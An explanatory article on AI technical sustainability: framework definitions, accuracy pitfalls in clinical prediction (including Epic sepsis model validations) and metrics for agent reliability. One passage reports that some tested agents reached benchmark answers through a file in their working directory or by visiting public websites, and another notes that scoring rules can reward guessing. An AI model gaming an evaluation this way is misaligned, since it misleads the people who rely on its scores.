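# Technical Sustainability of AI Systems: Safety, Accuracy, Reliability, Security and Robustness as Joint Design Goals

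## What it means for an AI system to be technically sustainable

An AI system is technically sustainable when it is safe, accurate, reliable, secure and robust, and stays so for as long as people use it. A system that passed its tests must still do its job months later, when the incoming data have changed and someone may have tried to tamper with it. The term does not refer to electricity use or carbon emissions. Roughly, accuracy is how close the outputs are to the truth; reliability is performing as required for a stated time; robustness is maintaining that performance when conditions change; security is protection against attackers; and safety is not endangering people, property or the environment.

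The term goes back to David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for the UK public sector from the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI. Leslie writes that "a technically sustainable AI system is safe, accurate, reliable, secure, and robust." He adds that securing these goals is "a difficult and unremitting task", and "unremitting" partly explains the word "sustainable". As Leslie describes them, most machine learning systems rely on a picture of the world that was fixed during training, while the world keeps changing. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that a system will still meet these goals a year later.

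### Social and technical sustainability in the Turing guide

Sustainability is one of Leslie's four principles, along with fairness, accountability and transparency. He treats accountability and transparency as rules for how people run a project, and fairness and sustainability as qualities the resulting system should have. He divides sustainability into a social part and a technical part.

For the social half, the project team fills in a Stakeholder Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about whom the system may affect and how. The team completes it when formulating the problem, again before launch, and at intervals once the system is live. It has to say which groups are most vulnerable, whether what the system predicts is a reasonable stand-in for what the project wants to achieve, and how the system might affect people's privacy or equal treatment under the law. For the technical half, the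 team works towards the five goals by testing, validating and monitoring the system and by keeping a log of safety self-assessments at each stage. Leslie expects the effort to vary with the system, so a spam filter needs less than a model that looks for cancer in blood samples.

The social and technical halves overlap a little. Near the end of the social questionnaire, Leslie asks whether maintenance allows for shifts in the underlying population, and whether the team has retrained the model to match. This is a technical question, but it belongs in the social questionnaire because a change in who uses a public service is both a social fact and a source of wrong outputs. A team that gives the questionnaire to its policy staff and the testing to its engineers, and never brings them together, will probably miss such a change.

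The meaning of "safety" is less clear, because Leslie uses the word in three ways. He puts the technical passage under the heading "Safety" and writes of "technical sustainability or safety", as if the two were synonyms. In the next sentence, he lists safety as one of five goals. Shortly afterwards, he tells teams to prioritise accuracy, reliability, security and robustness so that the system functions safely, which makes safety the purpose of the other four goals. He then defines those four but does not define safety separately.

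Defining "safe" as "accurate, reliable, secure and robust" may not matter to a busy project manager, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to test the guide's claims. Every system with those four qualities would be safe by definition, whatever accidents it caused. If safety is a separate goal, we can ask whether the other four are enough to achieve it. The separate meaning is more useful, so "technical sustainability" is best kept for all five goals together and "safety" for one of them.

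### What became of the term

The Alan Turing Institute's terminology has varied since then. In 2021 the UK's National AI Strategy recommended turning the 2019 guidance into practical workbooks. Eight followed, the sixth of which is Leslie, Rincón and colleagues' *AI Safety in Practice* (2024). It uses the phrase "technical safety and sustainability" and treats AI safety as the overall category, with four core components: reliability, performance, robustness and security. "Performance" replaces accuracy in this list, although the Institute's web page for the workbook also refers to "accuracy and performance".

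A year later, the Alan Turing Institute's *SAFE-D Principles* (2025), written with staff of the Ministry of Justice for use in criminal justice, again included safety as a part of sustainability. Sustainability is its first principle and has five core attributes: safety, security, robustness, reliability, and accuracy and performance. This is Leslie's list in a different order, except that safety now has a description, which covers long-term use and the resources needed to keep a system safe. The booklet is also clearer than the original guide about time. The institute says teams should think about harm "even well after the system has been deployed and the project completed", and calls this "a long-term (or sustainable) safety".

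Central government, meanwhile, now uses "sustainability" to refer to the environment. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated on 18 December 2025, has a principle called "environmental sustainability", which covers energy efficiency and effects on the climate and ecosystems. Most of the old technical content is now under "safety", where the framework calls for systems that are robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle and that operate reliably. A separate principle, "societal impact", covers much of what Leslie assessed as social sustainability. Accuracy is not in the short definition of safety, but it is among the questions that officials should put to suppliers. A civil servant who looks up "sustainability" in current guidance will therefore find a different meaning from Leslie's, and will have to look in two or three places to find all five of his goals.

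### How other frameworks divide the same ground

Three other frameworks cover nearly the same goals under different headings. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its ethics guidelines in 2019, the same year as the Turing guide. The European Commission lists seven requirements from these guidelines, including "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT, a set of guidelines that ties the group's requirements to data-protection law, lists the four components of this requirement, from resilience to attack to reproducibility (getting the same result again under the same conditions).

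The US reference point is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, three of which directly concern the five goals. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and says accuracy and robustness contribute to validity and reliability. The EU AI Act is the only one of the four texts with the force of law. Its Article 15, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

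| Framework | Name for the whole | Grouping | Missing from the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing guide (Leslie) | Technical sustainability, or safety | Five goals, with four of them serving safety | None |
| EU expert group | Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility | None, but robustness only names the whole |
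| NIST | Trustworthiness | Valid and reliable (with accuracy and robustness inside); safe; secure and resilient | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None beyond the article's title | Accuracy; robustness; cybersecurity | Reliability and safety |

The sources agree on much of the substance but use different labels, so a buyer who compares suppliers' documents by their headings will be misled. The expert group includes accuracy in "technical robustness", while NIST says robustness can conflict with accuracy. NIST takes its definitions of all the goals except security from an international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, so its wording is a better common basis than that of the other sources.

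NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The agency reports on the framework's web page that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these subjects concerns the five goals, so the technical definitions may well stay the same, but it is no longer safe to treat the 2023 wording as final.

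The two gaps in the last row of the table, reliability and safety, are smaller than they look. Article 15 does not use the word "reliability", but it requires systems to "perform consistently" throughout their life cycle. Safety helps determine which systems the article covers. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page defines as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

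### What Article 15 demands, and from when

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both internally and in its surroundings, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs and influence later results.

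For security, the provider needs, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs that an attacker has designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidential information.

The requirements set no numerical thresholds, so "appropriate" could mean almost anything until standards define it. The Commission is only required to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The duty to declare accuracy is probably the strictest in practice, because a customer can compare the declared figure with the system's accuracy on site.

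Nobody has to comply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that pushed the date back. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blame the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up governance and conformity assessment in the member states. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new Article 113 sets two dates for the high-risk rules:

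- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that other EU legislation already regulates

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names medical devices, toys and lifts among those products. It also notes that the legislators set fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards, so a company cannot count on more time if the standards are delayed again. A system already on the market before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This is quite a large exemption for a law about performance over the whole life cycle, because an old system may remain exempt even if its surroundings have changed, as long as its design has not.

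### Model, system and specification: a hospital example

An invented example illustrates the remaining concepts. A hospital uses a tool to screen 10,000 patients a month for a dangerous condition, which 200 of them have and 9,800 do not. The tool reads laboratory values and vital signs from each patient's record, computes a risk score, and sends an alarm to a doctor when the score passes a threshold.

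The *model* is the trained component that turns the readings into a score. The *system* is the model together with the laboratory feed, the software that applies the threshold, the doctors who receive the alarms and the procedure for what they do next. Where the system ends is a choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities across a boundary, and each of its components is a system in turn. A pager with a flat battery is a defective part if the hospital draws the boundary around the screening service, but it is outside the system if the hospital draws the boundary around the model. Patients depend on the service, so the wider boundary is the one that matters to them, and the hospital needs to know more than the supplier's accuracy figure for the model alone.

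The *specification* states what the system must do and under which conditions, including which patients it covers, which units the laboratory values arrive in, and how soon an alarm must reach a doctor. Unlike the specification for a payroll program, it cannot give the right output for every input, because nobody knows how to write down the rule that separates the 200 from the 9,800. That is why a trained model is used. The hospital has to specify rates instead, such as how many of the 200 the tool must find in a month and how many false alarms the doctors will accept. Avižienis and his co-authors allow for this by defining a specification as stating the acceptable frequency and severity of failures in a given environment, and a dependable system as one that stays within those limits.

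The model learns its rule from *training data*, here the records of earlier patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. From these it learns which combinations of readings went with the condition, and how often. These patterns are fixed once training ends. Suppose the hospital then takes over a children's clinic. A heart rate that would be alarming in an adult is normal in a two-year-old. A model trained only on adults cannot account for this, so its scores are wrong even though the code runs as before. This gap between the data the model was trained on and the data it now receives is called a *distribution shift*.

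### From fault to error to failure

Engineers had a vocabulary for things going wrong in computer systems long before machine learning became common. Avižienis and colleagues define a *failure* as the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state, whether visible to users or internal, that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is what investigators judge to be the cause of the error.

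Suppose the hospital's laboratory switches its unit for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness, from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A worrying reading of 36 in the old unit becomes 4 in the new one. The tool's software never checks units. This omission has been in the code from the start, as a *dormant* fault that did no harm while the laboratory kept to the old unit. It is also a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets an external fault do damage. After the switch, the tool stores the 4 and treats it as milligrams per decilitre, which is the error. The risk score comes out too low and no alarm reaches the doctor, which is the failure. Many errors never lead to a failure. Here, the score would have passed the threshold anyway if the patient's other readings had been bad enough.

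The vocabulary applies equally well to attacks. An intruder who deliberately alters the lactate values sets off the same sequence through the same missing check, which is partly why the taxonomy covers both security and dependability.

It fits the children's clinic less well, because no line of code is faulty and the model does what its training made it do. The taxonomy still covers this case, since a service can also fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the hospital specified a screening tool for "patients" but had adults in mind, the fault is in the specification, and the tool can fail even though it meets every written requirement.

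Avižienis and colleagues sort the remedies into four groups. In the case of the lactate values they would look like this:

- *Fault prevention* keeps faults from getting in. The hospital and the laboratory agree that every value travels with its unit.
- *Fault tolerance* avoids a failure although a fault is present. The software holds back any implausible value and sends the patient's record to a nurse.
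- *Fault removal* finds and repairs faults. Testers feed in values in the wrong unit before launch, see the missing check, and have it written.
- *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults remain, how often they will occur and what they would lead to. Somebody works out how often laboratories change their formats and how many of the 200 patients a silent change would put at risk.

Fault prevention and fault tolerance make the service trustworthy, while fault removal and fault forecasting give people reason to believe that it is. A hospital needs both, because a tool may be excellent without anyone being able to tell.

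This scheme does not include accuracy among its attributes. Dependability covers availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability, and security covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scheme could omit accuracy because its definitions start from "correct service", and for most software in 2004 it was reasonably clear what correct service was. It is not clear for a trained model, which is certain to produce some wrong outputs even when it performs well, so the specification has to set a limit on how many are acceptable.

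By contrast, the taxonomy gives maintenance a prominent place. It counts every modification during use as maintenance, and it treats maintenance as a form of development, which can introduce faults in all the same ways. When the hospital retrains its model on the children's records, it fixes one problem but in effect produces a new model, so it will have to check the results for adults again.

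## Accuracy: how often the output is right, and which errors matter

Leslie defines a model's accuracy as the share of examples for which it gives a correct output. NIST uses the definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723, where accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values or "the values accepted as being true". The two definitions are equivalent for a yes/no output, which either matches the truth or does not, but they differ when the output is a quantity. Suppose a tool predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for six days and the patient stays for seven. Under Leslie's definition, this prediction is an error, no better than a prediction of sixty days, but under the ISO definition it is fairly accurate. The ISO definition is the better general one because it works for both kinds of output.

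It also allows for the fact that testers rarely know the truth. Instead, they compare the output with a doctor's diagnosis, a billing code or a consensus definition that they accept as true.

### Why 98% accuracy can be worthless

The hospital's screening tool sees 10,000 patients a month, of whom 200 are ill. Each patient ends up in one of four groups:

- True positives (TP) are ill and trigger an alarm.
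- False negatives (FN), or misses, are ill and trigger no alarm.
- False positives (FP), or false alarms, are healthy and trigger an alarm.
- True negatives (TN) are healthy and trigger no alarm.

The usual measures are all built from these four counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of ill patients whom the tool finds
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real
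- Total cost = (cost of a miss × FN) + (cost of a false alarm × FP)

For rare conditions, Leslie recommends "precision and recall", but the only ratio he spells out is recall, which is true detections divided by true plus missed detections. A team that followed only his description would not count false alarms, and could get a perfect score by raising an alarm for everybody.

Suppose the tool catches 160 of the 200 ill patients and raises 490 false alarms, and that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The table compares the tool with two policies that need no model.

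| Policy | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 98.0% | 0% | undefined | 10,000 |
| Use the tool | 94.7% | 80% | 24.6% | 2,490 |
| Flag everybody | 2.0% | 100% | 2.0% | 9,800 |

Flagging nobody is the most accurate policy, but it is also the most expensive. It costs slightly more than flagging everybody, which is wrong 98 times out of 100.

The figure of 50 is made up, and a real hospital would struggle to defend any exact number, but it does not need one. The tool prevents 160 misses but causes 490 false alarms, so it is better than flagging nobody whenever a miss is more than about 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm. Few doctors would put the ratio lower than that for a dangerous condition.

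Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show this algebraically in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, and point out that judging a sentencing tool by its accuracy equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no classifiers at two of the three, with a share above 50%. Researchers may have good reasons to use accuracy when comparing algorithms on a standard dataset, but for a public body buying a system, one kind of error is usually worse than the other.

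The relative harm of the two errors also determines where to put the alarm threshold. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed illness as 50. If a patient has probability *p* of being ill, the expected harm is 50*p* from staying silent and 1 − *p* from raising an alarm. Raising an alarm does less expected harm when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%, provided the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A 50% threshold would maximise accuracy but miss most of the patients the tool is meant to find.

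*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. A common threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. At this threshold, in a test on 894 women, ADNEX found 414 of 434 malignant tumours (95% recall) and raised 164 false alarms, for an overall accuracy of only 79%. When the researchers corrected the model's probabilities to fit the new patients, its accuracy got worse, but the measure that accounts for how much each type of error matters did not.

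Clinicians from different countries, asked about the same decision, said they would operate if the probability that the operation was necessary was above a threshold of between 5% and 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 needless operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5. This ratio is a value judgement, and a supplier who chooses the threshold makes it for the hospital. It seems best to work out the result across the range of ratios that reasonable people defend, and to worry only if the decision changes within that range.

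Many buyers prefer a simpler rule, such as "recall must be at least 90%". Van Calster and colleagues argue that such rules have no basis in decision theory, because the number of false alarms needed to reach the target depends on the model and the patients. To raise recall from 80% to 90%, the hospital's tool must find 20 more patients, which saves 1,000 units. If this takes 2,000 extra false alarms, the rule makes matters worse. The objection is sound if the costs are known, but a fixed recall target is at least easy to check when they are in dispute.

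### An accuracy figure belongs to a test set

An accuracy figure describes how a model performed on a particular set of cases. NIST says the figure should always come with a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and with details of the test method.

The mix of cases can greatly change a tool's precision and accuracy, even when its error rates stay the same. The hospital's tool finds 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Suppose the supplier tested it on 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients, a convenient way to get enough ill ones. It would raise 800 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so the supplier could truthfully report a precision of 94%. In the hospital, where one patient in fifty is ill, precision falls to 24.6%, while accuracy rises to 94.7%, from 87.5% in the supplier's test.

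A sample with a realistic mix of cases may include too few rare ones to estimate recall precisely. A random sample of 1,000 patients would contain about 20 who are ill. If the tool finds 16 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%. Van Calster and colleagues cite an older rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group.

Measured accuracy also depends on the labels, the answers that testers accept as true. Suppose the hospital's records overlook 20 of the 200 ill patients, and the tool flags 16 of those 20. Those 16 correct alerts now count as false alarms, and measured precision falls from 24.6% to 22.2%. Labels can also identify the right patients but give the wrong time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey that gave 153 clinicians descriptions of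 eight real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On average, the clinicians wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that many developers use as their label. A model that predicted this label perfectly, an hour or two ahead, could still alert doctors hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

Leakage makes a test too easy. If two of a patient's hospital stays are in the training data and a third is in the test data, the model may do well by recognising the patient. The usual remedy is to split the data by patient, or better by date or hospital, before training. A subtler leak occurs when an input gives away the answer. For example, an antibiotic order in the record reveals that a doctor already suspects an infection.

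An overall figure can hide large differences between groups of patients, so NIST suggests reporting results separately for different segments of the data. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reported results by age for a model in three hospitals near Boston. The model found only 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, compared with 67% in patients over 69. But accuracy, calculated from their table, was about 99% for the younger group and 68% for the older one. Sepsis is so rare in young people that missing most cases hardly lowers their accuracy. A fairness auditor who compared only accuracy would conclude that the model served the young best. The model also raised false alarms for about a third of the older patients without sepsis.

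### The Epic sepsis model

The model in Boston was the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software in the United States. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it. An external validation tests a model on patients from a different place or period than those it was built on. This one covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

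Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation but 0.63 in Michigan. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Its accuracy works out at about 80%, against 93% for never raising an alarm. Doctors had not given timely antibiotics to only 183 of the patients it caught, the ones for whom an alarm might have made a difference.

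According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the hospital had not tuned the model first and had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag more patients. The threshold point is fair about precision, but it cannot explain the AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold. A higher threshold would also have pushed recall below 33%.

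Much of the gap probably comes from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", and both figures can be correct under their own definitions of sepsis. But Epic's labels depend on clinicians having noticed the sepsis, so a hospital that wants to catch cases its doctors have overlooked should not rely on them.

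In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) followed this up with 77,582 stays at the same hospital. Using the same model and patients, they changed only which of the model's predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
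| Only before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A seller could therefore quote 0.87 and a critic 0.47, and both would have calculated correctly. The last row is closest to what a doctor wants from an early warning, but it may somewhat understate the model's accuracy. Kamran and colleagues counted just ordering a blood culture or lactate test as a sign of suspicion, and doctors order these before they are sure. The model also had less data at that stage. Even so, it is hard to see a useful early warning in these numbers.

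### The second version

Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, about as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model, run in the background on the same patients, scored lower, at 0.65 to 0.84. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations used the new model in August 2025, while more than 100 still had the old one.

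False alarms remain the main weakness. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. The threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases with Emory's threshold, so a hospital has to measure recall on its own patients before choosing one.

The 2026 results may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers counted only cases in which doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may have prompted some of those orders. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study did not examine whether the model saved lives.

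The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies keep only the highest score per stay. In the Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues, a preprint, the unadjusted version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5% when scored this way. Tuttle and colleagues then checked, hour by hour, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and precision to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every real one. The hourly results are closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. When the 2026 team assessed individual predictions at their four sites, with a different method and the locally adjusted model, the AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.86 over the next four hours, although precision was only 2% to 4%.

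### When there is no single right answer

All of this assumes that somebody can mark an output right or wrong. That would be harder if the hospital also used a language model to draft discharge letters to family doctors, because two good letters about the same patient may have hardly a sentence in common.

Testers sometimes avoid the difficulty by asking questions with one right answer, such as multiple-choice questions, sums, or programming tasks where they can run the code. The scores are easy to compare but are little help in judging the accuracy of letters. Another shortcut is to count how many words a draft shares with a letter written by a doctor. This is easy but can be badly misleading, since "signs of infection" and "no signs of infection" differ by only one word.

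A better method is to break the letter into single statements and check each against the patient's record. If the letter makes 20 statements and the record supports 18, its precision is 90%. If the next doctor needs 12 facts and the letter contains 9 of them, its recall is 75%. Both figures are needed, because a model can avoid false statements by writing very little. The severity of errors also matters, because a wrong dose is far worse than a wrong ward number, but a plain percentage counts them equally.

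When there are thousands of letters to check, the judge will often be another language model, and its mistakes affect the result. Suppose 95% of the statements are true, and the judge rejects 5% of the true ones and accepts 10% of the false ones. The measured accuracy will be about 91%. The hospital can only discover this error by having doctors check a sample by hand, and it should also measure how often the doctors agree with one another. Asking readers which of two letters they prefer is easier, but it measures how well the letters read, so readers may choose a fluent letter that gives the wrong dose.

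The scoring rule must also account for a model declining to answer. If a wrong answer and "not recorded" both score zero, guessing can never lower the score, and developers who train for a high score will end up with a model that guesses. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and "not recorded" still scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The hospital would probably want a much heavier penalty for a wrong blood thinner dose.

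## Reliability: performing as required, every time and over time

A hospital may know how accurate its screening tool was last year without knowing how reliable it is, meaning how well it will perform next month and whether it would give the same patient the same answer twice.

Leslie calls a system reliable when it behaves as its designers intended. ISO/IEC TS 5723, which NIST quotes, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The two definitions give different answers for the children's clinic. The tool is reliable by Leslie's definition because its designers had adults in mind and it treats every patient as an adult, even though its scores for two-year-olds are wrong. By the ISO definition, its reliability depends on what the hospital required, which anyone can look up. That definition also includes a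 period and a set of conditions, and nobody can test a claim of reliability without them.

### What counts as a failure

Both definitions are hard to apply to a learned model, because its specification can only set acceptable error rates. The model therefore fails when it misses too many patients in a month, not when it misses a single patient.

Suppose the hospital requires the tool to find at least 150 of the 200 ill patients each month. A tool with a true recall of 80% finds 160 on average, but by chance it will find fewer than 150 in about one month in 30. Over a year, the chance of at least one such month is about one in three, even though nothing is wrong with the tool. If the requirement were 140, the tool would almost never miss it by chance, but a real fall in recall to 72% would go unnoticed in about three months out of four.

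The problem is harder with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that the classical definition of reliability needs a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that agents have none of these. If an agent rebooks the right flight without checking who the customer is, people may disagree about whether it failed. Users can ask for anything, and the surrounding software keeps changing.

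Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure several kinds of behaviour that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields associate with reliability, rather than estimating the probability that a system will run without failure. This is sensible, but an overall score of 0.87 is not a probability, so a buyer cannot use it to work out how many requests will go wrong in a month.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

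Agent A solves the same 90% of tasks every time and always fails the rest. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both would score about 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once.

Rabanser and colleagues separate the two by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's *outcome consistency*, 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)². Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

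| Eight runs of every task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved every time | 90% | 43% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 90% | almost 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Which agent is better depends on the job. A programmer who can check the result automatically and try again should prefer B, which will eventually solve nearly everything. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended should prefer A, because it can find out which requests A gets wrong and give those to its staff.

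If eight *different* tasks come in at random, though, both agents have the same 43% chance of completing them all. A is more useful only if similar tasks come up again, or if somebody learns to recognise the tasks it fails.

### How Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models

The researchers divide reliability into consistency, predictability, robustness and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

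| Dimension | What they measure | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks |
| | Actions taken, by type and by order | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs |
| | Cost, time and other resources | exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
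| | Discrimination | Chance that a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, changed wording | Accuracy after the change ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

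The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability (for which they use the Brier score) and robustness.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

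In the paper's tests, each agent did each task five times. Where they could, the researchers set the models' "temperature" to zero, which makes the choice of each next word less random. The outcomes still varied, because rounding in the chips' arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers can change a model's output. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made 20% of tool calls fault. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

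The researchers also had to correct their own measurements. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, reports that the original formula gave a consistency of zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. They also found three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including a file in the agent's own working directory and public websites that some agents had visited directly. An agent that looks up the answer will seem both accurate and consistent. The scores below come from the corrected version.

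### Consistency and overall reliability

The main finding is that accuracy rose quickly over two years of model releases, while reliability rose slowly. The most detailed figures, from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, allow a comparison of two models from the same product line released 13 months apart.

| | GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA: Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
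|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 80.8% |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Whether reliability lags behind accuracy here depends partly on the scale. Reliability scores start high, so even the least accurate of the 15 agents, which succeeded only 16.7% of the time, had an overall reliability of 0.69. It is fairer to compare how far each model reduced the remaining shortfall on each measure. On the airline tasks, the newer Gemini model cut the error rate by 53% and the distance to perfect reliability by 50%, so reliability barely lagged. On GAIA, the reductions were 61% and 38%, a clearer lag.

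This fits Rabanser and colleagues' narrower claim that reliability has improved moderately on structured tasks and barely on open-ended ones. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA, the consistency score was 0.82 for the types of action and 0.61 for their order. Its resource score of 0.69 means that cost, time and similar quantities typically varied by about 37% of their average across runs of the same task, which makes budgeting difficult. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

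High consistency can also mean that an agent reliably fails. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page reports that this small model from 2024 solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks, with an outcome consistency of 0.76. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists 79.5% of tasks solved and a consistency of 0.83. A buyer who looked only at consistency would think the two agents were nearly equally good.

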